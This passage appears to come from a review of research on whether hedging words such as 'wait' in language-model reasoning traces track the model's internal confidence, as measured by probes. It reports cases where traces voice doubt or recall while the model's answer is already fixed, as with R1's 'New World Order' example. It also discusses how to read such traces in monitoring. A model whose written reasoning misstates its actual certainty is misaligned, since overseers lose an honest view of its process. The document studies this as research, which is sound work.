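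The models seemed better at ranking hedges. Most of them ranked the hedges similarly across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. But the researchers had counted having no hedge as one of the expressions. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, a reader can therefore learn much more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it has.

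The internal confidence behind a given hedge also varied by task. In several models, it was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "likely" may express more confidence in an answer to an easy question than in an answer to a hard one.

The study covers short answers, and its prompt instructed models to use at most one hedge per sentence when they were uncertain. Models write long traces without such instructions, and the hedges in those traces could be either more or less consistent.

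### Confidence in the final answer

Some hedging corresponds to uncertainty about the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations at any point in the trace. These predictions are a more relevant measure of confidence for readers than the model's certainty about the next word.

On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the probes could often identify the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b near the start of the trace, well before the text revealed them. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, its probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA's harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually in both the text and the activations.

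The researchers then counted "inflection points", which are steps where the model backtracks, reconsiders or suddenly realises something. They classed 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces as highly confident, meaning that the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. These traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

The abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large changes in confidence overstates the result. The rate in highly confident traces is a bit less than half as high, and if all the traces were the same length, about 24% of the inflection points would be in the highly confident ones.

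The way the researchers divided the traces also exaggerates the difference. If R1 starts with 95% confidence, reconsiders and changes its answer, its confidence falls below 90% and the trace is counted in the less confident group. The highly confident group therefore can't contain any reconsideration that changed the answer.

Inflection points did not reliably coincide with changes in confidence either. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large change as in other stretches, but this was not true on GPQA. In gpt-oss-120b, inflection points tended to come before the change. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers included and how large a change they required. Boppana and colleagues provide moderate evidence that a model is less certain when its trace contains more reconsideration, but little evidence that a particular "wait" marks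 a change in its confidence.

### Doubt after the answer is fixed

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence at which the final answer becomes fixed the "commitment boundary". In their forced-answer test, it is the sentence that increases confidence the most. If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

Every trace has a largest increase in confidence, so the researchers also checked whether it was much larger than the others. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They had kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5. This makes a large jump more likely, but the total increase could still have been spread over many sentences.

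"Wait" and "but" were common on both sides of this boundary, and no word of this kind was more common on the same side in all three models. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of them, but not in Qwen3-14B. A reader therefore can't tell from "wait" alone whether the answer is still open.

A probe can detect the boundary while the model is still writing, so the model can skip much of the remaining text. When a probe stopped gpt-oss-20b's traces at the first sign of a final answer on MATH500, the model kept 89% of its full accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens. When the probe stopped the traces only after five consecutive signs, the model kept 98% of its accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens.

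Late doubts aren't necessarily empty, because the researchers identify in hindsight the boundary where the model commits to its final answer. Suppose a model is confident that a sum is 63, writes "Wait, let me recheck", finds a mistake and changes its answer to 73. This "wait" comes before the boundary, because the model commits to 73 only afterwards. If the recheck had confirmed 63, the same "wait" would have come after the boundary.

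A doubt that changes the answer will therefore almost always come before the boundary, so the finding that later doubts don't change it is partly true by definition. To measure how useful such doubts are, researchers would have to find every point where the current answer looks stable and count how often a "wait" there leads to a different answer.

Scalena and colleagues also warn that the later text may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions. Their method records only the most likely answer, so it would miss a doubt that lowered the model's confidence without changing that answer. But when a trace expresses doubt while the model keeps giving the same forced answer with high confidence, the words are a poor indicator of its uncertainty about that answer.

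Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Oops, Wait*. They find the point where the probability of the correct answer jumps, and call a "wait" before it "rethink" and a "wait" after it "recall". They compare two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000 of R1's traces.

Before the jump, s1.1-32B used "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But an early "wait" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to be followed soon by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. From its smaller training set, s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write the word but learned less well when to reconsider. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also learned by imitation, so imitation doesn't always produce empty hedges.

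Hwang and colleagues note that these are correlations, but their test of blocking words provides some causal evidence. When they suppressed the words most associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively", R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1-32B's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that these words contributed more to the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had more training.
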